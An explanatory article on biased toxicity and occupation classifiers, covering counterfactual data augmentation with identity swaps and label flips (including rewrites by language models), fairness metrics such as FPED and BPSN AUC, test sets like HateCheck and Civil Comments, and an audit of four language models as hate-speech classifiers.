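# Reducing gender and racial bias in text classifiers with training data written by language models

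## Why text classifiers react to words for gender and race

A text classifier is a model that assigns each text one of a fixed set of labels. Websites use classifiers to separate toxic comments from harmless ones, and recruiting software can use them to infer a person's occupation from a biography. Classifiers' mistakes often depend on which social group a text mentions. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) trained a toxicity classifier on Wikipedia comments and tested it on short, harmless sentences. It gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic, compared with 2% for "Some people are straight". It gave "Some people are Muslim" a 46% chance, compared with 4% for "Some people are Christian".

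One remedy is to add sentences to the training data so that the word for a group no longer predicts the label. People or simple programs wrote the first such sentences. Language models can now write them on request, which is cheaper and more flexible but introduces its own errors.

### How a harmless word becomes a cue

To build a classifier, developers collect texts, pay people to label each one, and train a model until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. This training does not separate words that make a comment toxic from words that merely appear in toxic comments. If most training sentences containing "gay" are insults, raising the toxicity score whenever "gay" appears reduces the training error, so the model will learn to do that.

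A word for gender or race is a spurious cue when it goes with a label in the training data but does not make that label correct. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) describes a causal test for such cues, which is to change only the feature and check whether the correct label changes. "Some people are gay" stays harmless whichever group it names, so the identity term (the word or phrase that names a social group) does not affect whether that sentence is toxic.

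*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) provides the classic measurement. It used 127,820 labelled comments from Wikipedia's Talk pages, where editors argue about articles, to compare how often identity terms appeared in toxic comments and in comments overall. About 9.6% of the comments in the paper's general test set were toxic. Multiplying that rate by the ratio of the two frequencies gives a rough estimate of the chance that a comment containing the term is toxic, shown in the last column below.

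| Identity term | Frequency in toxic comments | Frequency in all comments | Implied chance of toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 12% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| feminist | 0.05% | 0.05% | 10% |

Rounding makes the figures for the rarer terms unreliable, but the pattern is clear enough. A classifier trained on these comments has a strong statistical reason to react to "gay" and almost none to react to "black". How unevenly groups are mentioned depends on the dataset, and some groups may not be affected.

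Dixon and colleagues restored the balance by adding harmless text that contained the worst-affected terms. They took 4,620 samples from Wikipedia articles, assumed they were harmless (in a check of 1,000, 99.5% were), and added enough to bring each term back to the overall ratio of toxic to harmless text. They also balanced by length, because toxic comments tend to be short. For comparison, they trained a control model with 4,620 random article samples instead.

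On a test set of 77,000 template sentences, the spread in false positive rates across identity terms fell by 29%. (The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags.) The spread grew slightly in the control model, so the reduction came from the choice of sentences rather than the extra volume. On ordinary comments, the AUC, which is the chance that the model ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, barely changed, from 0.960 to 0.959. That is a good result for so little data, though about 70% of the spread remained.

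One classifier judged "You are a good woman" to be sexist. Park, Shin and Fung (2018), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, traced this kind of error to a set of 18,000 tweets whose creators had searched for terms such as "feminazi". The sexist tweets often contained words for women, and few harmless tweets did. When Park and colleagues trained the same kinds of model on 60,000 tweets that other researchers had gathered more systematically, the gap in false positives between male and female words almost disappeared.

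Better balance would not remove all the bias, because the labels can be biased too. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts. Participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57) and were more likely to find posts in African American English toxic. Adding harmless sentences does not correct a wrong label, and giving a rewritten sentence the same label as its original adds another example with the same mistake.

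Dialect is a separate source of bias. Classifiers wrongly flag posts in African American English even when they name no group and so contain no identity term to rebalance.

### Who bears the errors

Over-flagging harms writers, and the people most likely to write "gay" or "Black" in a harmless sentence are often members of the group or people describing abuse they have suffered, as Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) point out in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*. Missed abuse harms the targets who have to read it, and one classifier can do both kinds of harm to the same group. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that the services often relied on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. The services flagged reclaimed slurs and replies that challenged hate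 speech, but missed hateful messages in coded language, which names no group outright, especially when the targets were LGBTQIA+ people.

The harm also depends on what a website does with the score, and Dixon and colleagues distinguish bias in a model from unfairness in its use. If the site deletes every comment that scores above a threshold, a classifier that scores comments containing "gay" too high silences people who use the word. If the site publishes comments only after human review and sends high-scoring ones to reviewers first, the same classifier gets those comments published sooner and delays the others.

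Newer and larger models also appear to have this problem. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) describes classifiers that still penalise neutral and anti-racist comments for the groups they mention, and *When to Invoke* (2026) reports that large language models working as moderators are overly sensitive to minority identity terms. It is less certain how many of these false positives remain in large language models. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% for any other group. But eight of its 13 errors on Black targets involved reclaimed slurs, which the test includes only for some groups. With the wording held fixed, the gaps in false positives shrank toward zero, while the gaps in missed hate speech persisted. If that holds for other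 models, adding only harmless sentences to the training data now addresses the smaller part of the problem.

Biased classifiers can also harm the people whom a text describes, for example in hiring. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) used 397,340 online biographies to train and test classifiers that infer a person's occupation. The simplest model correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but 11.6% of those the model correctly identified, so a recruiter who relied on it would start from a pool more male than the profession. Switching the gender words in the biographies and removing first names changed between 4.6% and 12.2% of the predictions, depending on the model.

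### Identity swaps and label flips

Deleting words that identify a person's group only partly removes the bias. When De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names, pronouns and titles, the gender gaps narrowed with almost no loss of accuracy, but some stayed large. A second classifier could still guess the person's gender about two times in three from the remaining text, which included words such as "husband" and "women". Garg and colleagues replaced every identity term on their list with one placeholder, so the sentences with "gay" and "straight" had to get the same score. Both scored 61%, which means the classifier rated both as more likely toxic than not.

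Adding data avoids that problem because the classifier trains on the real words in contexts where the shortcut gives the wrong label. The added sentences are usually counterfactuals, which are sentences rewritten to differ from the original in one chosen respect.

An identity swap is meant to change or remove the group mentioned in a text without changing its label. For example, "You are a good woman" becomes "You are a good man", and both are harmless. With both versions in the training data, the gender word no longer predicts the label.

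A label flip changes the text just enough to make the opposite label correct. "I hate all women" becomes "I respect all women". The identity term stays put and now appears under both labels, so the training procedure has to find the difference in the verb. (Some label flips alter the identity term itself, and those can backfire.)

Swapping one identity term for another sometimes changes whether a comment is toxic. Garg and colleagues give the example of "That's so gay", an insult, which becomes "That's so straight", which is hardly one. Copying the toxic label onto the second sentence mislabels it. They also built a model that treated identity terms almost identically and compared it with the original classifier. The new model missed 83 toxic comments with identity terms that the original had caught. For 27 of those, one of the team judged that the correct label would have been different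 if the comment had named a different group.

### From word lists to prompts

Adding counterfactuals to a classifier's training data is called counterfactual data augmentation. The term comes from *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2018). For every training text $x$ with label $y$, the method adds a copy $c(x)$ with the same label, where $c$ replaces each gendered word with its partner from a dictionary of pairs such as he/she and queen/king.

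Even this method needed extra rules. "Queen Elizabeth" should not become "King Elizabeth", so they did not swap words that referred to a named person. "Her" can correspond to "him" or "his", so they used grammatical tags to choose between them. They tested the method on the task of working out which words in a text refer to the same person, where it cut the measured link between gender and occupation by 66% with no loss of accuracy.

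Park and colleagues applied the same idea to abusive language that year. In one of their networks, swapping gender words cut the gap in false positives from 0.254 to 0.040, while AUC on the original test data fell from 0.887 to 0.879. Garg and colleagues got weaker results with a list of 35 identity terms covering many groups. They measured how much the score changed, on average, when one term replaced another. On real harmless comments, augmentation lowered that figure only from 0.140 to 0.127, and on harmless template sentences it rose from 0.180 to 0.226. An alternative method adds no labelled sentences and instead penalises the model during training for scoring a sentence and its swapped version differently. It brought the figure on real comments down to 0.007.

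Word lists cover only the words somebody thought to include, and they ignore context. To find more words, *Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods* (Wadhwa, Bhambhani and colleagues, 2022) started from ten known pairs and searched automatically for words that occur in similar contexts. Training on data built from the longer list roughly halved the average change in score on toxic comments, though the test used the same list. The search also produced mismatched pairs such as "guy" and "wife". *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) gives an example of ignored context, in which dictionary substitution turned Amy, who held a Bachelor of Science, into Frank, who held a "Spinster of Science".

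People do not make that mistake. Kaushik and colleagues hired workers online to write label flips of film reviews, telling them to reverse the verdict, keep the text coherent and make no unnecessary changes. One worker turned a negative review of a sports film into a positive one by changing "worst ever scenes" to "wildest ever scenes" and raising the rating from 3 stars to 8.

The rewritten reviews showed that ordinary classifiers relied on shallow cues. A simple linear model trained on 1,707 original reviews classified 80% of the original test reviews correctly but only 51% of the rewritten ones, about what guessing would achieve. When trained on both kinds of review, it scored 83.7% on the originals and 87.3% on the rewrites. In the original reviews, "horror" had predicted a negative verdict and "romantic" a positive one. Editors had no reason to change either word when they reversed a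 verdict, so in the combined training data each word appeared under both labels and no longer predicted the verdict.

The combined set was twice as large, so the fair comparison is with training on the same number of original reviews. By that comparison, the linear model trained on the combined set was slightly less accurate on original reviews (83.7% against 85.1%). The combined set improved accuracy on data from other sources. BERT, a pretrained language model that the team adapted to the task, reached 85.1% on Amazon reviews when trained with the flips and 80.0% when trained without them.

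The obstacle was cost. Workers earned $0.65 for each rewrite, which took about five minutes, and the whole study, including a second task, cost $10,778. At that rate, a few hundred thousand examples would be hard to afford, though a few thousand are manageable.

Language models offered a way around this problem. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) steered a language model to produce looser rewrites of reviews with the opposite sentiment, and in some settings these made better training data than the hand-written flips. For identity swaps, *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues, 2022) gave a language model a few examples of rewriting and an instruction such as "make this not about Muslims". Given a comment arguing that headscarves are a cultural choice for Muslim women, the model returned one about yarmulkes and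 Jewish men. A substitution table is unlikely to pair headscarves with yarmulkes, and the edit only makes sense if the garment, religion and gender all change together.

Fryer and colleagues used the rewrites to test a toxicity classifier, and they still used automatic filters and human raters to check the language model's sentences before including them in the finished set. The more recent *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) keeps the dictionary for swapping gender words, then has a language model repair the result by rephrasing it with more context. It finally discards the sentences for which the smaller model being trained has the highest uncertainty, for example the top 30%. The method is meant to reduce bias in language models themselves, so the results do not carry over directly to a hate-speech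 detector.

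## Measuring the bias of a classifier

Adding counterfactuals to the training data is worthwhile only if it makes the classifier less biased, so researchers need to measure bias. They use several metrics, and a classifier can look fair by one and unfair by another. Some metrics compare how often the classifier makes errors on texts about different groups. Others change only the group mentioned in a sentence and compare the classifier's outputs for the two versions.

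### Gaps in error rates

A hate-speech classifier usually gives each text a score between 0 and 1, and a website flags the texts that score above some threshold. At that threshold the classifier has a false positive rate (FPR) and a false negative rate (FNR), which is the share of harmful texts that it misses. Dixon and colleagues, whose added Wikipedia text cut the spread in false positive rates by 29%, calculated that spread as

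$$\text{FPED} = \sum_{i \in I} \left|\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_i\right|$$

where $I$ is the set of identity terms, $\text{FPR}$ is the rate on the whole test set and $\text{FPR}_i$ is the rate on texts containing term $i$. (The abbreviation stands for "false positive equality difference".) The matching figure for missed harmful texts, FNED, uses false negative rates in the same way. Because both are sums, they grow with the length of the list. Fifty terms that each lie 10 percentage points from the overall rate give 5.0, and ten such terms give 1.0, so only results on the same list are comparable. Garg and colleagues instead average the absolute difference over all pairs of terms, which keeps the figure between 0 and 1.

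Occupation classifiers choose among many labels, so researchers compare true positive rates (TPR) for each occupation. This is the share of people in the occupation whom the classifier correctly identifies. For surgeons in the data of De-Arteaga and colleagues, the gap was −16.5 points, because the classifier recognised a smaller share of the women. Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *Intervention Lens*, combine the gaps for $K$ occupations into a root mean square:

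$$\text{TPR}_{\text{RMS}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{Gap}(y_k)^2}$$

Squaring prevents a gap in women's favour from cancelling one in men's favour, and it gives large gaps more weight. Two occupations with gaps of 16.5 and 2 points have a root mean square of 11.8 and a plain average of 9.25. The root mean square tends to be large on real biographies. It was 17.3 points for a classifier in *What's in a Name?* (2019) and 14.3 points for the one that Avitan and colleagues trained on unmodified text.

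The root mean square discards the direction of the gaps, which can matter more than their size. When De-Arteaga and colleagues kept the signs, they found a correlation of 0.85 between an occupation's gap and its share of women. The classifier was worst at recognising women in occupations where women were rare. They then simulated a series of such classifiers, where only the people correctly identified in one round were candidates in the next, and the rarer gender's share kept shrinking.

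### Measures that need no threshold

Error rates can change a lot with the threshold, and different websites choose different ones. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, avoid the choice by building on AUC, which measures only how well a classifier ranks texts. They split the test data into texts that mention a group $g$ and the remaining "background" texts. With $D^+$ and $D^-$ for the toxic and harmless background texts, and $D_g^+$ and $D_g^-$ for those about the group, the measures are:

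$$\text{Subgroup AUC} = \text{AUC}(D_g^- + D_g^+)$$

$$\text{BPSN AUC} = \text{AUC}(D^+ + D_g^-)$$

$$\text{BNSP AUC} = \text{AUC}(D^- + D_g^+)$$

Subgroup AUC measures how well the classifier separates toxic from harmless texts about the group. BPSN ("background positive, subgroup negative", where "positive" means toxic) AUC is low when harmless texts about the group score higher than toxic texts about anything else, which produces false positives at many thresholds. BNSP AUC compares toxic texts about the group with harmless texts about anything else, so a low value suggests that the classifier would miss toxic texts about the group.

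An early version of Perspective, the toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, shows why one AUC is not enough. On template sentences containing "homosexual", its subgroup AUC was 0.98, which is nearly perfect. Its BPSN AUC was only 0.43, so a harmless sentence with the word scored higher than a toxic sentence without it more than half the time. No single threshold could work both for sentences with the word and for sentences without it. A later version, whose developers used the balancing method of Dixon and colleagues, had a BPSN AUC of 0.91.

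Borkan and colleagues add a more sensitive measure, the average equality gap. For harmless texts, with $x$ drawn at random from the background and $x_g$ from the group, it is

$$\text{Negative AEG} = \frac{1}{2} - P\left(f(x) > f(x_g)\right)$$

where $f$ is the classifier's score. It runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and zero means that neither side tends to score higher. For "homosexual" it fell only from 0.50 to 0.45 between the two versions. The newer classifier still scored a harmless sentence with the word above a harmless sentence without it about 95% of the time. That may not matter to a website with a well-placed threshold, but it does matter to one that uses the scores to decide which comments moderators see first.

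Even the full set of measures can miss some bias. In one of the paper's simulations, a group's scores had the same average as the background scores but a wider spread, and none of the measures detected the difference.

### Changing only the group

Swap-based measures hold the rest of the sentence fixed. For a text $x$, let $\Phi(x)$ be the set of versions with a different identity term. The counterfactual token fairness gap of Garg and colleagues is the average change in score across those versions:

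$$\text{CF GAP}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \text{Unif}[\Phi(x)]}\left|f(x) - f(x')\right|$$

Averaging this over a test set gives the figures in the previous section, such as 0.140 for the original classifier on harmless comments. The average includes only texts of at most ten words or word-like units, because swaps in longer texts more often produce nonsense.

Sturman, Joshi and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble*, use the variance instead. If $C_i$ is the set of scores for all versions of sentence $i$, and there are $N$ sentences, the average counterfactual variance is

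$$\text{ACV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{Var}(C_i)$$

In one example, the initial classifier gave a hate score of 0.39 to a harmless request for a funny meme celebrating Jewish culture and 0.02 to the same request about Catholic culture, a gap of 0.37. Each score lies 0.185 from their mean of 0.205, so the variance is 0.185², or about 0.034. After retraining on rebalanced data, the classifier gave scores of 0.01 and 0.00, so the gap was 0.01 and the variance 0.000025.

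With two versions of a sentence, the variance is a quarter of the squared gap. Halving every gap therefore cuts the variance by 75%, so the same improvement sounds more impressive as a percentage reduction in variance than as a reduction in the gap.

The example also shows that error rates can miss a bias at some thresholds. The classifier flags only the Jewish version of the request at a threshold of 0.3, but it flags neither version at 0.5, so error rates at 0.5 show no difference between the groups.

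A high variance for religion does not identify the religion that scores too high. For that, Sturman and colleagues calculate a sliced average, which is the mean score for each group $s$ among texts with the same correct label $t$:

$$\text{SA}(s \mid t) = \frac{1}{|E_{s,t}|}\sum_{e \in E_{s,t}} f(e)$$

Here $E_{s,t}$ is the set of test texts about group $s$ with label $t$. The average on safe texts is analogous to the false positive rate, and one minus the average on unsafe texts is analogous to the false negative rate.

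All swap measures depend on the list of words to swap, and a classifier can do well simply because its developers trained it on the same list. Garg and colleagues held back 15 terms to check for this. Their strongest penalty for unequal scores cut the average gap from 0.140 to 0.002 on the 35 terms used in training, but only from 0.091 to 0.076 on the held-back terms.

### What the test sets can show

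Civil Comments, the dataset that Borkan and colleagues released, contains 1.8 million comments from online forums. Paid raters judged the toxicity of every comment and marked which genders, races, religions, sexual orientations and disabilities 450,000 of them mentioned. Human raters catch phrases such as "same-sex marriage" that a word list might miss. They found 8.0% of all comments toxic, compared with 13.7% of those mentioning women and 28.4% of those mentioning gay people. The dataset is good for measuring error rates on ordinary writing. But comments about different groups also differ in subject and tone, so a gap in error rates does not prove that the group's name caused it.

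The Measuring Hate Speech corpus addresses a different weakness, the reliance on a single yes-or-no label. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, had 11,143 people rate 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit on ten components of hate speech. A statistical model turns those ratings into one continuous score, from supportive speech at one end to calls for genocide at the other:

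$$\log\frac{p_{nijk}}{p_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

The left side compares the chance that rater $j$ gives comment $n$ rating $k$ on component $i$ with the chance of the next lower rating. The comment's hatefulness is $\theta_n$, and the rater's tendency to be harsh or lenient is $\alpha_j$. The difficulty of reaching a high rating on component $i$ is $\delta_i$, and the difficulty of moving up to rating $k$ from the one below is $\tau_k$. The model can correct for some raters being harsher than others, but not for a prejudice that all the raters share.

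The corpus separates supportive comments from neutral ones, which a yes-or-no label would not do. Researchers can therefore use it to check whether a classifier confuses supportive comments about a group with hateful ones. Kennedy and colleagues picked many comments that were likely to mention identity groups and to be either clearly hateful or clearly friendly, so the raw share of hateful comments in the corpus does not represent the share on the three platforms.

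Bias in Bios, the dataset behind the surgeon figures, was labeled without human raters. De-Arteaga and colleagues searched web pages for biographies whose opening sentence named one of 28 occupations, used that occupation as the label, and gave the classifier only the rest of the biography. They took each person's gender from the pronouns in the biography, which limits the dataset to men and women. The dataset has 118,400 biographies of professors and only 1,406 of rappers, but each occupation counts equally in the root mean square, so a few small occupations can change the result.

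*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) consists of short sentences written to test classifiers. The team interviewed 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate and devised 29 tests, each for one type of hateful or harmless text. The harmless texts, such as "I love immigrants" or a reply that quotes an insult to condemn it, are deliberately close to hate speech. Most sentences come from templates that the team filled with the names of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five annotators checked every sentence, and 3,728 remained after the team removed templates with any doubtful label.

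A BERT classifier trained on a popular set of tweets correctly labelled 34.9% of the template sentences about women, compared with 69% to 74% for each of the other six groups. The commercial filter SiftNinja was much more even, at 23% to 28% for every group, but only because it labelled nearly everything harmless. It detected only 9% of the hateful sentences in the full set. A small gap between groups is therefore hard to interpret without the error rates themselves.

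Röttger and colleagues stress that passing a HateCheck test shows only that a classifier lacks one specific weakness. Its test sentences average nine words and have no surrounding conversation. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the approach to ten languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalent. It therefore cannot measure how often classifiers wrongly flag reclaimed slurs.

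### Why template sentences can mislead

Templates make it easy to produce thousands of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, but the results can depend heavily on the wording of a few templates. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, took five toxicity templates from a later version of the Dixon test set and wrote 43 variants with much the same meaning. One variant changed "is a" to "can be described as a". For the same classifier, the false positive measure (FPED) fell from 7.69 to 5.78 (25%), and the false negative measure (FNED) rose from 1.22 to 2.77 (127%). False positives then looked like a problem about twice as large as false negatives, rather than six times as large.

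Although the test set was large, one template accounted for roughly 72,000 of its 75,700 sentences, so the overall result mostly reflected the classifier's response to one phrasing.

Templates can also make a classifier look better than it is. Borkan and colleagues found more bias on real comments than on template sentences for both versions of Perspective. The newer version improved on real comments under 100 characters, which its developers had targeted, but barely changed across comments of all lengths. Even on the short comments, results did not improve for Black and Asian people, groups for which the developers had added no harmless training text. Real comments are noisier than templates but closer to what the classifier will have to judge.

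Where templates are most useful is in isolating the effect of the group's name, provided that every group appears in every template.

### An audit of four language models

*Same Sentence, Different Construct*, published in November 2026, applied that condition to large language models acting as hate-speech classifiers. The audit used the 421 HateCheck templates that exist in identical form for all seven groups, 325 of them hateful and 96 harmless. Its measure, the within-template excess error, is

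$$\Delta_g = E_g - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{h \neq g} E_h$$

where $E_g$ is the share of templates that the model mislabels when they name group $g$, and the sum runs over the other six groups. A template that the model mislabels only for women counts as one full excess error for women. If the model also errs on three of the other six versions, the template counts as half an error. The calculation treats hateful and harmless templates separately.

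The researchers prompted four models in September 2026, asking each for a label, a confidence score and a short reason. All four had high balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful sentences and on harmless ones) on HateCheck as a whole, but they differed in how often they missed hate speech about women.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Excess false negatives for women, in points (95% interval) | Hateful templates whose label changed with the group |
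|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) | 6.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) | 2.2% |
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) | 10.5% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) | 0.9% |

The least accurate of the four models was also the fairest, so choosing by accuracy would have ruled it out. Hy4 also missed more hate speech about immigrants, by 2.9 points. Seven groups, four models and two kinds of error make 56 comparisons, and two or three of their confidence intervals would probably exclude zero by chance. GLM's 1.6-point difference could be one of these, but the differences for Hy4 and DeepSeek are too large to dismiss as chance.

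The models' stated reasons suggest what went wrong. Hy4 labelled "I really can't stand women like you" harmless, saying it expressed "personal dislike toward a specific individual", but labelled the same sentence about trans people hateful, saying it targeted them as a group. An automatic search for key phrases found this contrast in 22 of 30 templates for Hy4 and 9 of 16 for DeepSeek. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, but a moderator who relied on these explanations would still see a double standard.

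HateCheck's definition of hate speech lists sex as a protected characteristic, but adding it to the prompt did not close the gap. Hy4's excess for women went from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6. The audit treats the gap as unchanged, which is a little too strong. The intervals for both changes include zero, but also a reduction of about four points, so the definition may have helped somewhat. It clearly made the result for immigrants worse. The definition mentions national origin but not immigration status, and Hy4's excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points as statements that immigrants were not on the list began to appear in its reasoning.

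Across all of HateCheck, some models wrongly flagged harmless sentences about certain groups more often (a higher false positive rate), mostly because of the make-up of the test set. Of the 553 templates that name or target a group, 132 do not exist for all seven groups, including 81 with reclaimed slurs and 30 with innocent words that resemble slurs. Groups with more of these difficult sentences had higher error rates even if the model treated every group alike.

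The largest gap remained when the audit compared sentences that differed only in the group they mentioned. GLM still flagged harmless sentences about Black people 3.6 points more often. Reclaimed slurs cannot explain this remaining gap because the comparison excludes them. But the audit used only 96 harmless templates, and the interval runs from 0.2 to 7.8 points, so the true gap could be negligible or substantial.

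Some errors were spread evenly across the groups and so produced no gap between them. For example, MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of 173 sentences that quoted hate speech to condemn it. Other apparent errors may be disagreements over definitions. All four models got the same 26 sentences wrong, whereas independent errors would have overlapped on about three. In 24 of the 26, the models labelled abuse of individuals or of unprotected targets, such as "You are human garbage", as hate speech, which HateCheck does not.

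All four models come from Chinese companies, and the test used short English sentences, so the gaps may differ in size for other models or real posts. But the audit shows that a model can have high accuracy on a respected test set and still have a large gap for one group.

### Equal scores and equal error rates

Garg and colleagues point out that a classifier can pass every swap test and still have unequal error rates, or have equal error rates and still fail swap tests. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags "My neighbour is gay" and "Straight people moved in", but not "My neighbour is straight" or "Gay people moved in". It wrongly flags one of the two sentences about each group, so the error rates are equal, but swapping the group changes the decision every time.

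Now suppose that a classifier ignores identity terms, and that harmless posts about gay people often complain about insults by quoting them. The quoted insults cause false positives, and posts about straight people seldom contain any. The false positive rate is therefore higher for posts about gay people, even though swapping the identity terms never changes a score.

Experiments by Garg and colleagues show the same conflict. The table gives the average change in a harmless comment's score when one term replaces another, then the average gaps in error rates between terms. The "penalty" rows give results for their method, which penalises unequal scores during training.

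| Classifier | Score change after a swap | Gap in false positive rates | Gap in false negative rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.140 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| All identity terms replaced by one placeholder | 0.000 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Swapped sentences added to training | 0.127 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| Weak penalty | 0.071 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
| Strongest penalty | 0.002 | 0.041 | 0.112 |

The placeholder made swap fairness perfect and halved the gap in false positives, but it widened the gap in missed toxic comments by more than a third. The weak penalty improved all three figures modestly. AUC on the main test set stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method, so overall performance did not reflect these differences.

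The two goals are closer on a test set that contains every sentence for every group. A classifier that ignores the group's name has equal error rates on such a test set, because it gives the same answer to every version of a sentence. Its error rates can still differ between groups on natural text. After De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted the gender words from the biographies, there were none left to swap, but the correlation between an occupation's gender gap and its share of women was still at least 0.71.

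## Choosing what kind of sentences to add

Added sentences reduce bias only if they break an association the classifier has learned. Different kinds of sentences break different associations, so the first step is to find out what the classifier relies on.

### Finding the shortcuts

A pattern can correlate with a label in the training data without affecting the classifier's decisions. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) built an automated pipeline that tests for both the correlation and the effect. One of their test cases was a set of toxicity classifiers trained on Civil Comments, the dataset of forum comments with identity labels.

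The language model GPT-4o reads small batches of comments without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as any word from a list of religions. It writes each pattern as a line of code that checks whether a comment contains it. The pipeline merges duplicates and keeps the patterns that correlate with a label in both one part of the data and a held-out part. On Civil Comments, this reduced 1,695 proposals to ten.

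The pipeline then checks whether the classifier wrongly flags harmless comments more often when they contain the pattern, as it should if it relies on the pattern. If so, GPT-4o rewrites comments to remove the pattern while keeping the label. The line of code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the label. A pattern counts as a shortcut if removing it lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than three percentage points on average, and the drop is statistically significant.

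All ten patterns passed. Removing words for sexual orientation lowered BERT's toxicity probability by 49 points, and removing religious words lowered it by 43. These figures are upper limits on each pattern's own effect, because many comments contain several patterns and the rewrites removed them together. In a stricter test that removed one pattern at a time, nine of the ten passed for BERT.

The patterns covered six of the dataset's eight identity categories but missed "male" and "female", so a team worried about gender bias would still have to test those words itself. A simpler search for the single words most associated with toxicity did worse, returning only insults.

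The largest drop, 67 points, came from removing derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid", which UNMASK also counts as a shortcut. When the pipeline found no shortcuts in two sentiment classifiers, Ravuru and Srivastava explained that sentiment words are what the task measures. Insults are surely part of what a toxicity classifier should measure, so it is hard to accept that they are a shortcut. A person still has to decide whether a classifier should rely on the words the pipeline finds.

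They did not train on the rewrites, partly because the edits could introduce new patterns. Instead, they used the patterns they had already found to select balanced groups of real comments, and retrained BERT's last layer on those. Accuracy in the worst of 16 groups (one for each combination of identity category and label) rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. Rebalancing existing comments is therefore a serious alternative to writing new ones, if the dataset has enough harmless comments about each group.

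### A worked example

Suppose a training set has 10,000 comments, and 10% of them are toxic. "Gay" appears in 200 comments, 120 of them toxic. "Straight" appears in 300, 30 of them toxic. No comment contains both words. The table shows how several remedies change these counts.

| Remedy | Comments with "gay" | Toxic share | Comments with "straight" | Toxic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 60% | 300 | 10% |
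| Swap all 500 comments | 500 | 30% | 500 | 30% |
| Swap only the harmless ones | 470 | 26% | 380 | 8% |
| Flip the 200 "gay" comments | 400 | 50% | 300 | 10% |
| Add 1,000 harmless "gay" sentences | 1,200 | 10% | 300 | 10% |

Swapping gives every "gay" comment a "straight" copy with the same label, and every "straight" comment a "gay" copy. Both words now appear in the same 500 contexts, so the data gives the classifier no basis for treating them differently. But the 30% rate for these comments is still almost three times the overall rate, which the copies have raised to 11%. Harmless comments about sexual orientation are therefore still at risk of being misclassified, and the word "straight" is now a cue, which it wasn't before.

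Deleting the word from the copies instead of replacing it would do even less. It would add 200 comments without "gay" and leave the original 200 unchanged, with 60% of them toxic.

Rewriting each "gay" comment to flip its label adds 120 harmless comments and 80 toxic ones. Among the resulting 400 comments, every word that the edits leave in place, including "gay", appears in equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, so the classifier has to learn from the words that changed. But "gay" is still a strong sign of toxicity compared with the rest of the data, and in some experiments label flips have raised false positives. Flipping all 10,000 comments would remove that contrast, though it would take 50 times as many rewrites and train the classifier on data in which half of all comments are toxic.

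The result of a label flip also depends on which words the editor changes. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) shows, in a simplified mathematical model, that a genuine signal looks spurious if the edits never change it. If editors always turn "hate" into "respect" and leave other hostile words in place, those words appear under both labels and no longer help the classifier predict the label. The classifier can then do worse than one trained without any flips.

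*How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (2021) examined which features classifiers weighted most heavily. Training on label flips shifted weight from topic words such as "football" to gendered words in sexism detection, and to slurs in hate-speech detection. The paper treats both shifts as improvements, because sexism concerns gender. But more weight on gendered words is a warning sign if the goal is to stop a classifier from reacting to the word "women".

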